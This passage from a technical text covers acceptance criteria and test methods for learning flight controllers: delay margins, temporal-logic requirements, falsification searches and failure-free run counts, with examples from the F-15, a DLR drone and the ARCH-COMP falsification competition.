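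The drawback of storing gains is the number of sets needed. Ten airspeeds, ten altitudes and four weights make 400 sets. Allowing for any one of ten control surfaces to jam in any of five positions raises this to 20,000. Allowing for any two to jam together adds another 450,000. The computer can interpolate between stored sets, but Jacklin and colleagues warn that this may work badly when the airplane's behavior is strongly nonlinear.

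A gain schedule for damage also has a time limit, because the computer must work out which surface has jammed, and where, before it can select the right gains. A wrong diagnosis gives the airplane gains meant for a different failure. The F-15's second-generation networks did not need this diagnosis, which is an advantage of learning.

Sometimes a single fixed gain is enough without learning. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and damage that raised $a$ to 3, no adaptation gain could keep the deviation of the one-gain loop within four times its starting value. A fixed gain of 4.5 limits the deviation to about 1.9 times its starting value, and keeps the loop stable for any $a$ from 0 to just under 4.5. Learning could extend this range only slightly, because no gain can stabilize the loop when $a$ reaches 5.

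This protection reduces the undamaged airplane's delay margin on every flight, to 0.31 seconds with $a=1$ from 0.52 seconds with the gain that the slow learner reached. The example also favors the fixed gain, because the damage changes only one number. Real damage can make a roll command pitch the airplane or reverse the effect of a control, and no single gain corrects both the healthy and the reversed response. Developers who want approval for learning in flight should therefore have to identify the damage that neither a fixed gain nor a reasonable schedule can handle, and show that learning meets its deadline in those cases.

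## Writing and testing a criterion

A tester could not apply the requirement that "training shall converge quickly and stably" to a learning controller, because it doesn't specify the quantity that must settle, the tolerance, the deadline, the faults, or the number of test runs that may fail. The two examples below supply these details, one for a controller that learns in flight and one for a frozen network. Their thresholds are illustrative.

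### A criterion for a controller that learns in flight

The first example covers pitch control after damage. Each simulated run lasts 60 seconds, starting at the moment of damage. The airplane flies steadily with realistic sensor noise until second 40, when the pilot changes the commanded pitch by 5 degrees. The change comes late because estimates can decay during calm flight.

| Condition | Illustrative limit | Failure it should catch |
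|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | Within 1 degree from second 3 to second 40, and again from second 43 to the end | Late correction, decayed estimates |
| Overshoot | Never more than 8 degrees from the command | A deviation close to the 16 degrees from which the airplane cannot recover |
| Weights | None larger than 10, and none moving by more than 0.2 between seconds 10 and 40 | Divergence and drift |
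| Command reversals | At most 4 in any 2 seconds, counting only swings above 0.5 degrees that the pilot did not command | Oscillating weights, chattering commands |
| Delay margin | At least 0.2 seconds | Learned gains that are too high |
| Reversion | If a run breaks any limit above, a monitor switches learning off within 0.1 seconds, and the deviation stays below 16 degrees | Faults that the other limits detect but cannot stop |

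The drift limit still allows a weight to grow large over time. A weight that grows by 0.2 every 30 seconds passes, yet reaches 10 after 25 minutes. The testers should therefore also start some runs with the weights already at their limits.

To measure the delay margin, the testers freeze the weights at several moments in a run and add delay until the loop becomes unstable. The weights have to be frozen because, as Jacklin and colleagues note, the standard linear methods do not apply while the controller is learning. A monitor can't run this test in flight, so the developers have to translate the delay margin into a limit on something the monitor can read, such as the learned gain. In the one-gain loop from the section on Lyapunov proofs, with the machine's growth rate $a$ at 1, any gain below 7.2 leaves a margin of at least 0.2 seconds. If damage raises $a$ to 2, the gain must stay below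 6.6 to keep that margin.

A tight deadline makes the delay margin harder to meet. Suppose the one-gain loop must reduce a starting deviation of 1 to within 0.05 of zero in 2 seconds, and must have a delay margin of 0.2 seconds once it has learned.

| Adaptation gain $g$ | Settling time | Delay margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 s | 0.52 s | Fails on time |
| 10 | 1.2 s | 0.32 s | Passes |
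| 100 | 0.38 s | 0.13 s | Fails on delay |

Gains from about 3.7 to 37 pass when $a$ is 1, and gains from about 2.7 to 17 pass when $a$ is 2. A criterion with only one of the two limits would push the developers toward one end of the range.

### Turning the sentence into a number

Engineers can write such conditions in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on measurements that change over time. The tracking condition becomes

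$$G_{[3,40]}\,(|e|\le 1)\ \wedge\ G_{[43,60]}\,(|e|\le 1),$$

where $e$ is the tracking error in degrees, $\wedge$ means "and", and $G$ means "at every moment in the interval". The operator $F$ means "at some moment in the interval". The choice between them matters, since $F_{[0,3]}(|e|\le1)$ would accept an oscillation that passes through the band once.

The notation also gives each run a margin, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate this with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. A run that peaks at 119.6 in that time has a margin of about 0.4, and one that peaks at 120.2 has a margin of about −0.2.

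When a criterion has several conditions, the testers should divide each condition's margin by its limit and take the smallest result as the overall margin. Suppose the settled error reaches 0.8 degrees of the permitted 1, and the peak reaches 7 degrees of the permitted 8. As fractions of their limits, the margins are 0.2 for the settled error and 0.125 for the peak, so the peak is closer to failing, even though its margin in degrees is larger (1 compared with 0.2).

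A margin is more useful than a pass/fail result, because testers can see how close a run came to failing and search for conditions that reduce the margin. A formal proof may also supply a quantity to monitor in flight. Tiwari suggests building monitors from the Lyapunov-like functions his method finds. Such a monitor would raise an alarm if the function rose where the proof requires it to fall, which would mean the real airplane no longer matches the model.

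### A criterion for a frozen network

For a frozen network, the example criterion covers the training procedure as well as the network that comes out of it:

1. Before the first run, the developers write down the data, the stopping rule, the limits and the rule for choosing the network they will release.
2. They train 29 networks, each with its own random seed and with a different random tenth of the training data left out. They report all 29, including any that diverge.
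3. They fly each network through the same 500 simulated scenarios. Each may break a safety limit in at most 1% of them.
4. The largest tracking errors of the 29 networks may differ by at most 1 degree. In 200 listed critical states, the commands of any two networks may differ by at most 2 degrees.
5. They release the network whose commands in the critical states are closest to the group's median, after it passes a final test on scenarios that nobody has used before.

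The number 29 comes from the earlier calculation for a procedure that produces one bad network in ten.

In the fifth step, the developers choose a typical network instead of the one with the fewest failures, whose low count may be partly luck. Suppose all 29 networks truly fail in 2% of scenarios. Each would fail about 10 of the 500, but the best one would typically fail only about 4 by chance. If the developers released that one, they would report a failure rate of 0.8% for a network that really fails 2% of the time. Testing on fresh scenarios corrects the figure. Choosing a typical network also makes it more likely that the next retraining will produce a similar one, though the developers give up some performance if some networks really are better than others.

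If nobody plans to retrain the network, failing the fourth step need not lead to rejection, but the final test should include the states where the networks disagree.

### Building the tests

Jacklin and colleagues recommend running as many tests as possible on the cheapest simulator that is good enough, and checking the results against better simulators. The most basic simulator they describe is a linear model on a desktop computer, which is enough for comparing learning algorithms and finding rough stability boundaries. The next level adds nonlinear behavior, actuators and sensor errors. It is followed by simulators with a cockpit and real flight computers, and then by an actual aircraft on the ground, connected to a simulation of its flight.

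Some faults rule out the lowest level. A stuck rudder pushes the airplane constantly to one side, and a linear model can't represent that.

The F-15 team checked that its software behaved consistently from one level of testing to the next. As Larson and colleagues describe, the developers ran the same inputs through the design model, the computer code generated from it, and the flight hardware with a simulated airplane. The hardware results never exactly matched the earlier ones, because the aircraft's data bus carried 16-bit numbers where the model used 64-bit ones, so the testers had to accept a tolerance. Testers of a learning controller should compare the weights as well as the commands, since small rounding differences can add up in the weights before they affect the commands.

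The team wrote each requirement as a "shall" statement, and both the test conductor and a witness judged whether the result passed. When a test failed, they wrote a discrepancy report and continued to the end of the test series. After a flight, they fed the recorded stick and pedal movements into the simulator and compared its motion with the airplane's. The two matched very well except for the yaw network's signal, which was very small. This is good evidence that the simulator is accurate for a maneuver with a stabilator stuck at trim, but it provides little evidence of its accuracy for types of damage the team never tested in flight.

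Testers also have to choose the starting conditions for each run. For any flight controller, these include airspeed, altitude, loading, gusts, noise, and the type and timing of the fault. For a learning controller, they also include its initial weights. Some runs should start with the weights that a reboot would load, some with weights left by an hour of calm flight, and some with weights adapted to an earlier failure.

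*Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System* (Weiser, 2025) describes a complete test program for a conventional controller without learning. The controller flies a solar-powered drone of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) with a 27-meter wingspan and a planned weight of 136 kilograms. The first stage is a grid of automatic pass-or-fail tests on commands, gusts, wind, stuck or runaway control surfaces, and lost airspeed data. Each disturbance test also runs with the controller off, and the controller fails if the airplane moves more with it on. The same comparison, with learning on and off, would suit a learning controller.

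The whole grid takes about two hours on a 16-core computer, so the developers can repeat it after every significant change. They also measured how many of the software's branches the tests reached. Early reports showed that they needed more tests of faults and extreme conditions, and the final grid reached them all. Full coverage would mean much less for a neural network, because a network runs the same code whatever its weights are.

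### Searching for the worst case

A grid covers only the combinations someone put in it, and adding parameters soon makes it too large to run in full.

In 2005, Jacklin and colleagues described two tools for the problem. The Automated Neural Flight Controller Test (ANCT) ran simulations with random inputs or every combination of the inputs an engineer specified, and scored how far each result broke the engineer's limits. It could also use a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most damaging test cases and varies them to produce new ones. Robustness Analysis for Control Law Evaluation (RASCLE) found unstable regions in few runs by changing conditions in the direction that reduced stability fastest. A search like RASCLE's can stop at a local worst case, so testers should start it from many points.

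Weiser used a genetic algorithm combined with a local search to look for the worst mix of gust, flight condition and errors in the aerodynamic model. The search found a vertical load of 2.39 g, above the 2 g limit, and violations of the overspeed and stall limits. Weiser then ran 3,000 random simulations with each of the three worst parameter sets and 3,000 with the normal one. None of the 12,000 runs exceeded the worst values from the search. In these runs, the excessive load depended on the gust and the flight condition, and hardly at all on the model errors. Weiser concluded that retuning the controller would probably not help and that operators should avoid such gusts.

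Researchers call the search for a violation *falsification*, and newer methods try to find one in fewer simulations. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, published in February 2026, learns a simplified model of the system and calculates inputs that should make the system violate the requirement. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead use a language model to propose each test input. They give it the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, the results of recent attempts, and the moment when each attempt came closest to failure.

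They tried their method on 21 requirements from a yearly competition, whose latest round appears in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026). Compared with the tools in the 2025 round, it ranked first or tied for first on 14 requirements. But on one requirement for a neural network controller, it found a violation in only 1 of 10 attempts, while random sampling found one in all 10. On another, and on a steam condenser controlled by a neural network, it found none, although the best competing tool succeeded every time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language model, which had at most 100 simulations per attempt against up to 1,500 for the other tools. Still, failing to find a violation is weak evidence that none exists, and testers should use several different methods.

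The results also show that random testing can miss violations. For a requirement on a system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground, random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The best competing tool and the language model both found one with their first simulation every time.

### How many runs without a failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Search methods are suited to the first two. Acceptance also requires an estimate of the probability of failure, and the simplest way to get one is to run many random tests and count the failures.

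If a controller fails with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the testers need enough failure-free runs to make that chance 5% or less:

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed | Time for 60-second runs on real flight hardware |
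|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 208 days |

The second row shows why Weiser chose 3,000 runs for a failure probability of one in a thousand. The third is practical only on simulators that run faster than real time or on many machines at once. If one failure occurs, the testers need 473 runs instead of 299 to support the 1% claim, provided they planned for that possibility in advance. When simulations take a lot of computation, *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next runs and estimate the failure probability. The estimate also depends on how well that model fits.

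The failure rate an authority should allow depends on how often the controller has to act. If serious damage happened once in ten million flight hours and the controller failed to save the airplane in 1% of those cases, those failures would cause one loss per billion flight hours. But if the controller also learns on every ordinary flight, a 1% failure rate per flight would be intolerable, so the two situations need separate tests with separate limits.

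The calculation leaves out several things:

- **Simulator error.** If the simulator omits an actuator lag, all 300,000 runs omit it too. More runs make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.
- **Untested faults.** The result applies only to the mix of conditions from which the testers drew the runs. By the formula, 15,000 random F-16 runs without a violation would support a failure rate below 0.02%, although the search tools found a violation at once.
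- **Averaging over faults.** Suppose the testers make 300 failure-free runs, 30 for each of ten faults. The overall rate is then below 1%, but for any single fault the 30 runs show only that the rate is below about 9.5%. Supporting 1% for every fault takes 2,990 runs.
- **Dependence between runs.** Three hundred runs that reuse the same ten noise recordings and the same starting weights carry much less information than 300 independent ones.

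Any change to the controller, including a new adaptation gain, restarts the count.

### How a criterion misfires

A developer can meet a badly written criterion without making the controller any safer, either deliberately under pressure or by accident.

The band may be too loose. With a 5-degree band instead of a 1-degree band, a controller that oscillates by 4 degrees forever counts as converged. The band should be based on the task, for example on how precisely a pilot must hold the pitch to land.

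The observation window may be too short. In Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' car example, the run that peaks at 119.6 meets the requirement, yet the car exceeds 120 shortly after the 20-second window ends. The 60-second runs in the example criterion could miss a failure in the same way. Rohrs's machine took up to 19 minutes to become unstable, so some runs need to last as long as a flight.

Smoothing can hide oscillation, and so can recording too few values. If the pitch swings by 5 degrees twice a second, a one-second moving average of the error is zero throughout. If a command changes sign at every update, it appears constant when only every eighth value is recorded. The testers should therefore apply the limits to unfiltered data recorded at the full update rate.

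Developers can also discard runs. A controller that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure. If the developers run five such series, with small changes between them that don't really affect the failure rate, the chance that at least one series succeeds is about 23%. An assessor who sees only the successful series can't tell that any others failed. Logging every failed test and finishing the series, as the F-15 team did, is a good defense, especially if the developers also have to state in advance how many series they will run.

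Because of the reversion rule, a controller could also satisfy the last row of the table by switching off its learning a second after every failure. A run that ends in reversion must therefore still count as a miss on tracking error. If the fallback controller can't fly the damaged airplane, the run counts as a loss.

A criterion can also reject a good controller. About 4% of Weiser's automatic tests failed. In several of them, software that protects the airplane from stalling or overspeeding had activated as intended, which counted as poor tracking. Weiser improved the evaluation to handle such cases. That was reasonable, but a developer could also hide a real fault by relaxing a test after seeing the failures. Developers should have to justify each change with a reason that doesn't depend on the result, and then rerun every test.

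Weiser thinks wrongly passed tests are much rarer than wrongly failed ones, because an oscillation or instability would push at least one measurement past its limit. This doesn't hold for an oscillation that stays inside the limits, like the roll oscillation that fell within the F-15's dead zone. Weiser recommends that a person check the passed tests once before final clearance. For a learning controller, that person should look at plots of the weights and commands as well as the pass marks.
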